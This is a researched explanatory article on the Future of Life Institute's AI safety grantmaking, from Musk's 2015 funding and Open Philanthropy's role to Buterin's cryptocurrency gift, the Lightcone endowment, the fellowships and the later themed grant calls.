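# Anthony Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute's AI safety grants, from Musk's 2015 gift to Buterin's 2021 donation

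## Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute and the 2015 grants funded by Musk

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US charity that works on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Five people founded it in March 2014, according to an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, the Tufts University researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. FLI has funded AI safety research since 2015, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, paid for most of the first grants. Since 2021, FLI has been funded mainly by a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

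AI safety research means work on keeping AI systems reliable, controllable and beneficial, and related work in law, economics and policy. In 2015 the field was very small, and the systems that most worried its founders did not exist yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the text of FLI's first call for research, sorted the technical work into four problems: proving that a system meets its specification, making sure that a system that does so doesn't still behave badly, stopping intruders from manipulating it, and keeping people in control once it is running. Concern about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, motivated this work.

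Aguirre came to AI safety from cosmology. He earned a doctorate in astronomy at Harvard in 2000, spent three years at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and then joined the Santa Cruz physics department, according to ITIF's *Anthony Aguirre*, a profile from a Washington technology think tank. He also helped create Metaculus, a forecasting website. He already had experience giving away research money. He and Tegmark founded the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) in 2006 to fund speculative physics, according to FQxI's *About Us*. The John Templeton Foundation, a charity interested in science and religion, provided about $6 million for its first four years, as Physics Today's *Foundational Questions Institute* (2005) reported.

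### Aguirre's posts and pay

US charities file a yearly return, Form 990, that lists their income, spending, assets, grants and senior pay. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* compiles FLI's returns from 2014 to 2024, which give the most reliable outline of Aguirre's career at the institute.

| Year of return | Aguirre's post | Pay from FLI |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | Director | None |
| 2020 | Secretary | None |
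| 2021 | Secretary | $62,118 |
| 2022 | Board secretary and executive director | $391,144 |
| 2023 | Executive director and board treasurer | $466,686 |
| 2024 | Executive director and board secretary | $474,839 |

FLI reported $513,622 in total compensation for Aguirre in 2024, including $38,783 of other compensation. By the spring of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* listed him as president and CEO and Tegmark as founder and chair. Aguirre is still a professor at Santa Cruz.

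During the 2015 grants, Aguirre was one of FLI's five unpaid directors and also had a university job. FLI reported no salaries before 2021. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, helped fund the 2015 round and called FLI an all-volunteer organisation in its write-up. It thought this arrangement was cheap and somewhat risky.

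### Musk's pledge and the call for proposals

In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Tallinn paid for it, according to the Cambridge existential risk centre he also co-founded (CSER, 2015). The participants produced a paper on research priorities, and FLI published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter. Musk had attended the conference, and on 15 January he pledged $10 million. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his statement: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

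A week later, FLI issued its request for proposals, offering about $6 million of the $10 million for work lasting up to three years. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 were for small teams with a defined piece of research. Centre grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million were for founding a research centre on AI policy and forecasting. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science and a fifth to policy, with the rest split equally between education and a combined category of law, ethics and economics.

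The Future of Life Institute (FLI) required proposals to be topical, meaning that they aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial and not simply more capable. It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI far surpassed its 2015 abilities. Reviewers then rated each proposal on expected good per dollar, considering its scientific merit, feasibility and cost, the team's qualifications, and the chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding. A project that was unlikely to succeed could therefore win a grant if its success would be important enough. FLI wanted projects that conventional funders would turn down. Its question-and-answer page, *An International Request for Proposals*, also warned applicants against "fishing for money", meaning repackaging an existing research programme to fit the theme.

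The review had two stages. Applicants first sent a summary of a few hundred words (up to 1,000 for a centre), a draft budget and a CV by 1 March. At the end of that month, Tegmark (2015) announced in *AI grant results* that about 300 had applied, asking for a total of about $100 million. Expert reviewers chose roughly the strongest quarter. These applicants had until 17 May to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre, which outside referees read in confidence. A panel met in late June to rank the proposals, and on 1 July FLI named 37 winning teams. It planned to give them about $7 million over three years.

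About 12% of applicants won grants, as did about half of those who reached the second stage. Applicants requested $100 million and received about $7 million. The average award was about $189,000, or about $153,000 without the largest, which gave the philosopher Nick Bostrom $1.5 million to set up a centre shared between Oxford and Cambridge. This was the only centre grant, and at 21% of the total it was very close to the share FLI had planned for policy. The four conference and education grants in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* add up to $448,807, about 6% of the money, compared with an expected 15%.

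### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

The $6 million was not enough to fund all the good proposals. Open Philanthropy had followed the competition closely in case this happened. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising ones. In about May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. After the June panel, it decided to give $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had rated among the strongest.

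Another reason was that Musk's money came on the condition that FLI fund $2 million of proposals in each of three years. A one-year, $100,000 project would use part of the first year's allowance but leave $100,000 unspent in each of the next two years, so FLI could hardly fund short projects and still spend the whole $6 million. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such condition. Lempel also reworked the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year schedule.

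Open Philanthropy also had a say in the selection through Amodei, who joined the review panel and argued for 11 first-round proposals. Ten of them advanced, and four eventually won grants. About eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, so its contribution came to roughly $148,000 for each extra project, close to the round's average of $153,000 excluding Bostrom's centre. This is only a rough estimate, because FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by trimming other grants.

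Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel's choices but critical of the process. FLI had estimated how many first-round proposals were of high quality, but Open Philanthropy's staff read them and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. Open Philanthropy attributed the gap to FLI's double role as a partner in judging the proposals and a charity asking for money. FLI had also told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, although the call for proposals had advertised project grants starting at about that amount. Some applicants considered withdrawing because the process required so much work for so little money. Open Philanthropy suspected that a few strong teams did withdraw, and that this was partly why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. In hindsight, that under-representation looks like the round's most serious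 flaw, since every leading AI model now uses deep learning.

### What the money bought

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University worked on what he called "unknown unknowns". A planning program normally picks the action with the highest expected payoff across the possibilities its designers thought of. Dietterich proposed algorithms that would detect when a situation fell outside those possibilities, rule out unsafe actions before maximising the payoff, and refer hard cases to a person.

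Owain Evans planned to improve how software infers what people want from what they choose. The usual methods assume that people choose well, so they would treat habitual procrastination as a preference for unfinished work. Evans planned to build common human failings into the model, to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Paul Christiano proposed a system that would do what a human operator would have done if asked. The obstacles he named were that the system might predict the operator wrongly and that the operator might have to oversee matters too complex to follow unaided.

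One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a project that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this grant and a smaller one from Oxford would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

Open Philanthropy reviewed the results after eighteen months. It mostly withheld project names to avoid harming reputations, so its review doesn't show how it judged the grants to Dietterich, Evans or Christiano. It thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more were promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the grants. It was less enthusiastic about six policy and strategy projects, and about eight grants to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to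 work out how to do the most good with limited money. It thought the recipients of those eight grants would probably have done similar work anyway. Of the eight projects near the cut-off, six had gone fairly well. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. Open Philanthropy did name a few efforts, including a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt ran at a large machine learning conference in 2016, which it thought had helped to build the field.

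It also became more worried that researchers were presenting work they would have done anyway as safety research. FLI had promised to refuse such proposals, but the peer review seems to have missed some.

These assessments deserve some discount because the funder was judging its own grant. The judgements on individual projects came largely from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before moving to Open Philanthropy, and he had low confidence in them. FLI staff also read the page before publication. The field was small, and funders and applicants often knew each other. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed, among other ties, that one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and that the director of an applicant institute shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

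Several of the grants now look like good early bets on people. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whose project was also about learning human values, went on to lead a new Center for Human-Compatible AI, for which Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years. At OpenAI, Christiano helped develop training from human feedback, which companies later used to make chatbots follow instructions. Evans went on to test language models for truthfulness. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute lasted longer than most academic centres of its kind before Oxford closed it in 2024. It is unclear how much of this resulted from FLI's money, since most of these people were already working on the subject before 2015.

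FLI ran a second, smaller round in 2018, which gave about $2 million to ten researchers for work on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Musk was again a donor, alongside the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy had given FLI $100,000 in general support, mainly to organise another call for technical research, and that money probably helped pay to run this round.

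### How much of the $10 million Musk paid

FLI's figures for the first round differ. In July 2015 it recommended awards of about $7 million, which fits $6 million from Musk plus $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. Its later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million for the same number of recipients. FLI issued the multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants, and a committee could reduce or stop each one after reading the annual report, which probably explains the difference. If so, cuts and lapses reduced the planned total by roughly 7 to 10%.

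The pledge itself is harder to trace. FLI's returns show contributions of about $10.4 million from 2015 to 2018, which is close to the amount pledged but covers all donors. If all the grant money passed through FLI's books, Musk paid at most about $9.2 million in those years, after subtracting Open Philanthropy's share. But FLI had announced that it would direct the grants through a donor-advised fund (an account at a sponsoring charity from which the giver recommends grants) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Money that went from Musk to the fund and on to a university would not have appeared in FLI's returns. Some of the grant money evidently did pass through FLI, which spent about $9.4 million in those four years and paid no salaries.

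Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reports one later payment, $4 million from the Musk Foundation to FLI in 2021. It is unclear whether this completed the old pledge or was a new gift. FLI's current *Finances* credits Musk with "seed funding" but gives no amount. The evidence supports a figure close to $6 million from Musk for the first round, plus an unknown part of the second. It does not establish that he had paid the full $10 million by 2018, though many accounts describe the whole sum as a donation.

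### Aguirre's part in the 2015 round

The record of Aguirre's part in the competition is thin. Tegmark was its public face, reporting the number of applications, announcing the winners and speaking to the press. Dewey, then a research fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, did much of the administration and was one of Open Philanthropy's main contacts. Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, described Dewey as the FLI programme officer overseeing the grants. Aguirre appears in the award announcement as one of six people to contact, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) as a speaker at an effective altruism conference. As a director, he shared responsibility for the programme. It is unclear whether he read proposals, because FLI kept its outside reviewers anonymous, and nothing published at the time credits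 him with designing the call.

There is better evidence that the design came from FQXi, the physics funder he ran with Tegmark. Mladiinfo's *Call for Proposals, Physics of Information*, a reprint of FQXi's call for its 2013 round, has the same two stages as FLI's call, with the same length for the first summary (300 to 500 words) and the same 15-page limit for a full proposal. Both calls rate proposals by impact per dollar and list eight factors in the same order, in nearly the same words. Both discourage proposals that the National Science Foundation would be likely to fund. FQXi's grants for that programme also went through a donor-advised fund at the same Silicon Valley foundation, according to the John Templeton Foundation. By coincidence, FQXi also picked 37 winners in 2013, from 211 applications, as the University of Waterloo's *IQC researchers awarded FQXi grant* (2013) reported, so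 its applicants had somewhat better odds than FLI's.

FLI clearly reused text and methods that Aguirre had helped to build at FQXi, so he probably had some influence on the 2015 design. But the reuse doesn't show who adapted them, since Tegmark had also led both organisations. FLI did change how winners were chosen, which bears on Aguirre's own power over the grants. In a 2006 guest post on the physics blog Cosmic Variance, Aguirre explained that he and Tegmark made FQXi's scientific decisions on the advice of review panels. Under FLI's 2015 call, the panel's final ranking was to determine the winners.

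## Turning Buterin's cryptocurrency into a lasting fund

Before 2021, FLI was a small charity. It raised $481,825 in 2020 and ended the year with $2.4 million, according to ProPublica. In 2021 it reported contributions of $670.5 million, almost all of it from Vitalik Buterin in a cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu. Buterin attached no conditions to his gift, whereas Musk's pledge had obliged FLI to fund a fixed amount of work each year.

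### Tokens that Buterin had not asked for

Shiba Inu is a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency that began as an internet joke and has few practical uses. Someone using the name Ryoshi created it in August 2020 and gave half of the tokens to Buterin, who had not asked for them. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) reported in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* that Ryoshi argued the coin would grow and survive as long as Buterin didn't sell.

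By May 2021 the tokens were worth billions of dollars on paper. On 12 May Buterin announced that he had sent more than 50 trillion of them, along with some other meme coins, to the India Covid Crypto Relief Fund. This volunteer group, also known as CryptoRelief, bought oxygen and other medical supplies. The gift was worth an estimated $1.2 billion. Buterin gave FLI a separate batch the same year and destroyed most of the rest.

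These values are the number of tokens multiplied by the latest market price. But that price may come from a small trade, and few buyers may be willing to pay it. Someone selling trillions of tokens soon runs out of those buyers and has to accept lower and lower offers. News of a large sale can also push the price down before the sale happens. Shiba Inu fell 33% after Buterin's announcement, reducing the value of all tokens on the market to $7.6 billion. The relief fund held about a tenth of them, so its share fell from roughly $1.1 billion to $760 million. The head of the exchange Crypto.com told McGregor and colleagues that the market could not absorb 50 trillion tokens and that the fund should sell slowly.

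### What FLI got for its tokens

Buterin, who criticised FLI's direction in 2026, has said he expected it to get only $10 million to $25 million for its share. That is 1.5 to 4% of the value FLI put on the gift. By his account, FLI got about $500 million.

Buterin's figure can be roughly checked against FLI's tax returns. A US charity records donated assets at their market value when it receives them, and if it later sells them for less, it reports the difference as a loss. FLI reported losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022. Subtracting both from its 2021 contributions leaves about $457 million, $43 million less than Buterin's figure.

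The gap probably arises because some of the 2022 losses were not from the tokens. FLI earned $4.4 million in dividends and interest that year, and Shiba Inu pays neither, so FLI must already have put some of the money into ordinary investments. Shares and bonds both fell sharply in 2022. If FLI had sold all its tokens by the end of 2021, only the first loss would count and the proceeds would be about $547 million. Buterin's figure is close to the middle of this range. The total also includes the $4 million that the Musk Foundation gave in 2021, so both ends of the range should be slightly lower.

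Even the low estimate is 18 times the most Buterin expected. FLI kept between two-thirds and four-fifths of the gift's paper value, a very good result for such a thin market. The tax returns don't show who managed the sale. Aguirre was FLI's board secretary at the time.

### Why FLI's net assets fell by $525 million in 2022

FLI announced a $25 million grant programme in 2021 but spent only $16.1 million in total that year. Its net assets fell from $537.1 million at the start of 2022 to $11.6 million at the end. Its return for 2022 reports a deficit of $464.7 million, which is $60.8 million less than this fall. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position*, which it filed with the German parliament's lobbying register, explain the difference.

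| Change in FLI's net assets, 2022 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | 537.1 |
| Donations, dividends and interest | +4.4 |
| Grants to other charities | −372.7 |
| FLI's own programmes and administration | −6.3 |
| Losses on assets it sold | −90.0 |
| Losses on assets it did not sell | −60.8 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 11.6 |

The deficit on Form 990 includes a loss on an asset only if the charity sold the asset. FLI also had $60.8 million of unrealized losses, which reduced its net assets but weren't counted in the deficit. It had only $11.4 million of investments left in December, so most of these losses were probably on assets it gave away.

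Grants therefore account for 71% of the fall, and investment losses for most of the rest. The investment losses came to $150.8 million, more than twenty times the cost of the 2015 grant round. That was 28% of what FLI had at the start of the year, while the main US share index lost about 18%, including dividends. FLI may still have held some cryptocurrency or other risky assets, but its accounts don't itemise them.

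### Where the $372.7 million went

FLI gave about half of the money to two new charities that its directors ran. Lightcone Foundation received $162.6 million and the Future of Life Foundation $25.0 million. Kindora, a commercial database of grant-makers, dates both grants to 2025, but the recipients' returns show that the money arrived in 2022, according to Siviq, a website that transcribes charities' filings.

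Lightcone received $112.6 million of its grant as publicly traded securities. It had no employees and ended 2022 with $147.7 million, mostly in securities, with smaller holdings in hedge funds and private companies. The Future of Life Foundation's stated purpose includes "developing and supporting institutions". According to its return on Siviq, the foundation spent nothing in 2022 and kept its $25.0 million in cash for work starting the next year.

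That leaves $185.1 million. FLI's financial statements don't list the recipients, and Kindora's list has no other grant close to that size. It does include $10 million from FLI to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which had also handled the 2015 grants. Kindora dates this payment to 2024, but FLI's return for that year shows only $2.5 million to that foundation. FLI's grants in 2023 totalled less than $10 million, so FLI must have made the payment in 2021 or 2022. Even if it was 2022, about $175 million remains unexplained.

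A grant to a foreign charity could account for much of this. Form 990 requires the names of US organisations that receive more than $5,000, but only the region and amount for foreign ones. Lightcone's return lists a related charity in Geneva, Future of Life Institute Europe, whose main activity is making grants. However, there is no direct evidence that the missing money went there.

### What outsiders can see

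FLI describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment, money that a charity keeps and invests to pay for future work. When a donor requires this, the charity has to report the money separately and follow the donor's terms. Buterin set no such terms. FLI's board chose to save the money, so it could also choose to spend it.

Charities must state on Form 990 whether they have an endowment, directly or through a related organisation. Those that answer yes must publish its opening balance, investment returns, spending and closing balance. FLI answered no for 2024, according to its return on Siviq, and Lightcone answered no for 2022. They may have been using a narrower definition of an endowment than FLI's website does. Because both answered no, neither return includes the schedule that would best show how quickly the fund is shrinking.

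Lightcone is a supporting organisation, a legally separate charity that exists to fund or serve another charity. It formally supports the Future of Life Foundation, as does FLI, according to FLI's 2024 return, although FLI is a much larger operation and receives most of Lightcone's money. Both charities explain their grants to others by saying that they share the foundation's mission.

This status exempts Lightcone from some of the rules for private foundations, which generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year and publicly name their large donors. Lightcone's return still lists its assets, directors and direct grants. FLI's return doesn't include those assets, so someone reading only FLI's 2024 return would see a charity with $6.3 million.

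The public can learn less about grants made through a donor-advised fund, because the sponsoring charity reports them alongside its other clients' grants and does not have to say which donor recommended them. When Lightcone put $10 million into such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022, it described the purpose on its return only as charitable work in support of its mission. Donors can choose to give more detail, as FLI did for its $2.5 million payment to the same foundation in 2024, when it named the four organisations and the research topic that the money was for.

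### The same directors on both sides

Lightcone's board in 2022 consisted of Tegmark as president, Aguirre as secretary, Chita-Tegmark as treasurer, and Tallinn. The same four ran the Future of Life Foundation, where Aguirre took over from Tegmark as president on 30 October. All four were also on FLI's board, along with Krakovna. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married, as the returns disclose.

Lightcone counted one of its four directors as independent, while the Future of Life Foundation counted all four. Lightcone's answer looks more accurate, because the form's definition excludes paid employees of a related charity, and FLI paid Aguirre and both Tegmarks that year. Lightcone also reported that its board checked for conflicts of interest during 2022 and found none.

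The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which an outside auditor approved in June 2026, report that FLI spent $46.2 million that year and ended it with total assets of $5.7 million. After debts, it had $4.3 million, enough for about a month at that rate. Lightcone gave it $45.2 million, and all other contributions totaled $36,821. According to the auditor's note, one donor provided 99% of FLI's income.

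According to the audit, FLI's executive director was on the boards of Lightcone, the Future of Life Foundation and five other charities. The audit doesn't name him, but FLI's latest return lists Aguirre as executive director. He therefore helps to run both the charity that asks for the money and the one that grants it. At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308 for salaries and other expenses that FLI had paid on its behalf, and FLI owed the foundation $430,343 for consultants.

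The endowment gives FLI a dependable income and frees it from constant fundraising. FLI says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions and that the endowment protects its independence. But it also means that no outside funder can refuse the next payment. In 2015 Open Philanthropy read applications itself and criticised FLI's process, whereas Lightcone's directors would largely be reviewing their own work.

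### How long the fund could last

Lightcone's 2022 return lists assets of $147.7 million, a firm but old figure. The aggregator Kindora lists $174.4 million and labels its data 2026, but the asset figure is probably for the end of 2024. The grants Kindora lists include $21.05 million to FLI, exactly what FLI reported receiving from related organisations in 2024. Another aggregator lists assets of $78.7 million.

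The higher figure is plausible. Kindora lists about $46 million of grants that Lightcone appears to have made in 2023 and 2024, and $6.5 million that Lightcone received from FLI, probably in 2023. To reach $174.4 million, Lightcone would have needed about $66 million from investment gains or other donors. US share prices rose by more than 50% over those two years, so investment gains alone could have provided this.

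The table shows how long each amount would last if Lightcone kept paying FLI $45.2 million a year. Lightcone also funds other groups. Its total expenses in 2024 seem to have been about $34.1 million, $13 million more than it gave FLI, so the last column adds that $13 million to the yearly spending.

| Lightcone's assets | Years at $45.2 million, no investment return | Years at $45.2 million, 5% return | Years at $58.2 million, no investment return |
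|---|---|---|---|
| $174.4 million (probably end of 2024) | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| $147.7 million (end of 2022) | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| $78.7 million (date uncertain) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

If Lightcone did have $174.4 million at the start of 2025, the money would run out between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. A 5% return on that amount would provide $8.7 million a year. To pay FLI $45.2 million a year indefinitely at the same return, Lightcone would need about $900 million, more than Buterin's whole gift was worth on paper.

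These estimates could be too pessimistic. FLI spent more than two and a half times as much in 2025 as in 2024. If Lightcone's total payments returned to about $34 million a year, its assets would last around five years even without investment returns. The untraced $185 million matters more, because if a related charity still has most of it, FLI could draw on about twice the assets shown in Lightcone's accounts.

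## Awarding fellowships and research grants since 2021

In June 2021, soon after Buterin's gift, FLI announced a multi-year $25 million grant programme. This was about 5% of what it got for the tokens, although VICE World News later gave $25 million as the size of the gift itself. FLI planned Shiba Inu grants to fund projects and Vitalik Buterin Fellowships to train people, possibly starting with high school summer programmes. The programme covered AI, but FLI also wanted to reduce anything that damages cooperation between countries, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and nationalism fed by biased media.

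The Future of Life Institute no longer uses the Shiba Inu name. Its *Grantmaking work* now lists fellowships, yearly batches of grants to institutions, and calls for proposals on particular themes.

### The Buterin fellowships

The fellowships fund research on "AI existential safety", which the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* defines as either analyzing the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and which research would make one less likely, or doing technical work that could, if it succeeded, help reduce the risk to extremely low levels. Examples include predicting whether a system would behave dangerously in unfamiliar situations, and giving AI systems goals that don't reward deceiving their overseers. Work on preventing self-driving cars from crashing or on making AI more capable qualifies only as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential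 risk. This definition is much narrower than the 2015 call, which accepted anything meant to make AI more robust or beneficial.

New PhD students can apply, and so can current students who would otherwise lack funding for this research. FLI pays tuition and fees for five years, with possible extensions, plus $10,000 for research costs. Fellows at universities in the US, UK and Canada also get $40,000 a year to live on. Postdoctoral applicants need a mentor at their host university, which can be in any country, according to Harvard FAS's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*. In 2021 FLI planned to fund postdocs for three years.

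FLI shortlists PhD applicants and refunds their application fees for up to five programmes. New students must be admitted by a university as well as selected by FLI.

FLI chose eight PhD fellows in 2022, three in 2023, two in 2024 and two in 2025. Six of the 15 were at Berkeley. FLI also named one new postdoctoral fellow in 2023 and two in 2024. Stipends and research funds for 15 PhD fellows would cost about $3.2 million over five years. Tuition might double that, so the PhD fellowships probably account for no more than a quarter of the $25 million.

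Several fellows have done well. Stephen Casper of MIT studied how to find prompts that make language models produce harmful text. With two other fellows, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, he also worked on a survey of the weaknesses of training from human feedback, the method Christiano helped develop. Yawen Duan contributed to a broad survey of AI alignment. Zhijing Jin became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, where her group has tested whether AI agents can share a limited resource without using it up. FLI also credits the fellowship with her group's papers on political bias and on content moderation in different countries. Those subjects are only loosely related to existential catastrophe, and FLI's own definition would not automatically cover them.

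By the 2025 round, FLI required fellows to agree to give half their gross pay to charity if, within two years of finishing the fellowship, they take a job at a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The condition applies even to jobs on safety teams. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Amodei had helped choose FLI's grantees in 2015.

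The condition might keep some researchers independent. It could also deter good applicants, because these companies have the most advanced models to study and employ many of the people who work on technical safety.

In 2024 FLI added a PhD fellowship in US-China AI governance. Applications for the latest technical and governance PhD fellowships closed on 21 November 2025. FLI will not take applications for any fellowship in the autumn of 2026. It says it is reassessing the programme and has no date for reopening it.

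### Calls on particular themes

FLI has also invited proposals on subjects it chose itself. The table gives either the amount awarded or the most that FLI offered.

| Call | Money | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of nuclear war (opened 2022) | $3 million offered | 10 |
| AI and the UN's development goals (2024) | $150,000 awarded | 10 |
| Designs for global AI institutions (2024) | $90,000 awarded | 6 |
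| AI-driven concentration of power (2024) | Up to $4 million offered | 13 |
| Religious projects on the AGI race (2026) | Up to $1.5 million offered | 16 |

The nuclear research is conventional science. The largest known award, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Impacts of Nuclear War on Agriculture and Global Food Security*, gave $500,000 to Alan Robock of Rutgers University. His team had estimated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, mostly by starvation, as soot blocked sunlight and harvests failed. They estimated that a war between the US and Russia could kill more than 5 billion. But the team had used only one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model.

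The two smaller calls, which the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced together, paid $15,000 per project, enough for a paper but not a research programme. More than 100 people or teams, most of them from poorer countries, applied for the ten development grants. The six institutional designs included a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, and a global agency for AGI.

FLI's call on power concentration funded work ranging from technical projects to investigative journalism, according to the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was one recipient. Another call, with a first deadline in February 2025, was for projects to engage different groups in society with AI. According to the rules reproduced on Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, applicants first sent three 200-word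 statements, and FLI promised to tell them within three weeks whether to write a full proposal.

The newest round differs most from the 2015 model. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, applicants could ask for $30,000 to $300,000 and had to identify moral "red lines" that AI developers must not cross. FLI gave priority to projects that could show an impact within a year. The winners include a declaration by Islamic scholars, a curriculum for pastors and a network of about 350 churches. Experts reviewed the proposals in confidence, as in 2015, but FLI also directed applicants to its own position on AI so they could check that they agreed with it. Grantees may run public awareness campaigns but may not use the money for lobbying as US law defines it or to support political candidates.

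### The shift away from technical research

The grants to institutions show the change most clearly. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists 16, worth $8.6 million. The largest were $1.86 million to FAR AI, which supports neglected safety research, and $1.4 million to the Alignment Research Center for testing whether advanced models have dangerous abilities. The institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) highlights six grants, worth $4.2 million. The table sorts both lists by each grant's main purpose.

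| Main purpose | 2023 | 2024 highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $4.62 million (54%) | None |
| Governance and economic research, and policy training | $2.14 million (25%) | $1.61 million (39%) |
| Advocacy, journalism and public engagement | $0.50 million (6%) | $0.69 million (17%) |
| Mixed or other | $1.33 million (16%) | $1.85 million (45%) |

The mixed grant in 2024 went to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which both promotes research and tries to shape policy. The Federation of American Scientists received $1.5 million to study how AI affects nuclear, biological and other global risks.

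The table somewhat exaggerates the change, because the 2024 list is only a selection and leaves out the fellowships. FLI also joined a funding round for computer chips that could enforce limits on their own use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, ran that round.

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) continued to fund work outside technical safety research. The eight awards in its *2025 Grants* include support for a journalism project, a film and television company, a faith initiative in Utah, a "pro-family" AI project and a fellowship for European policy careers. Another recipient, CARMA, researches the risks of advanced AI and advocates for its findings. None of the recipients is mainly a technical safety laboratory like FAR AI or Redwood Research, both of which FLI funded in 2023.

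FLI's tax returns for 2023 differ from its annual report because the report lists the grants FLI recommended and the returns list those it paid. FLI spent $9.9 million on grants that year, of which about $6.5 million probably went to Lightcone. The remaining $3.4 million could not have covered all 16 grants, so a donor-advised fund or a related charity probably paid for most of them. Anyone judging FLI's priorities from its returns alone would therefore miss much of its technical funding. The two biodiversity conservation recipients on Kindora's list got about $1.3 million, more than twice as much as the technical safety recipients listed there.

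### What a fair test would compare

FLI publishes lists of its fellows' papers and most of the papers from the two small 2024 calls. Neither FLI nor anyone else appears to have published an evaluation of the programme as a whole, although Open Philanthropy did review the 2015 round.

Lists of papers don't show what the money changed. Leading computer science departments usually fund their PhD students, so many fellows would probably have earned the same degree without FLI. The fellowship may still have let them choose a safety topic that their supervisor's grants would not have covered.

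A fair test would compare fellows with shortlisted applicants whom FLI narrowly rejected, counting how many in each group still work on existential safety after about five years. Researchers who didn't know whom FLI had funded could also rate both groups' work. With only 15 PhD fellows, the comparison would detect only a large effect, but FLI could improve it by including postdocs and working with other funders that run similar fellowships.

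Grants for public engagement need a different test. FLI could randomly choose half of the willing churches to take part in a project first, then survey both halves about AI. It should also compare the results with what else the money could buy. The $1.85 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI would pay for at least four PhD fellowships, even if tuition doubled their cost.

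### The letter to Nya Dagbladet

In August 2022 Tegmark signed a letter offering the editor of Nya Dagbladet, a small Swedish online newspaper, $100,000 for a media project. FLI would pay the money to a foundation that the newspaper was setting up. According to VICE, Nya Dagbladet had published antisemitic articles and Holocaust revisionism, and one of its editors had urged readers to support a violent neo-Nazi group. Expo, a Swedish anti-racist organisation, obtained the letter through a public records request and first reported the offer on 13 January 2023.

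FLI never paid the money. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) describes a seven-step process. FLI received a proposal, vetted it, decided that it intended to fund it and told the applicant. It then investigated the applicant further, offered a binding contract and paid. By its account, FLI rejected the proposal during the further investigation in November, after finding that the newspaper had endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right doctrine of keeping ethnic groups separate. Expo first contacted FLI on 15 December.

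FLI called the letter a non-binding statement of intent. But Tegmark had written that FLI had approved the grant and would pay it promptly once the foundation was registered, and he didn't mention any further checks. The applicant could reasonably have taken this as a final decision.

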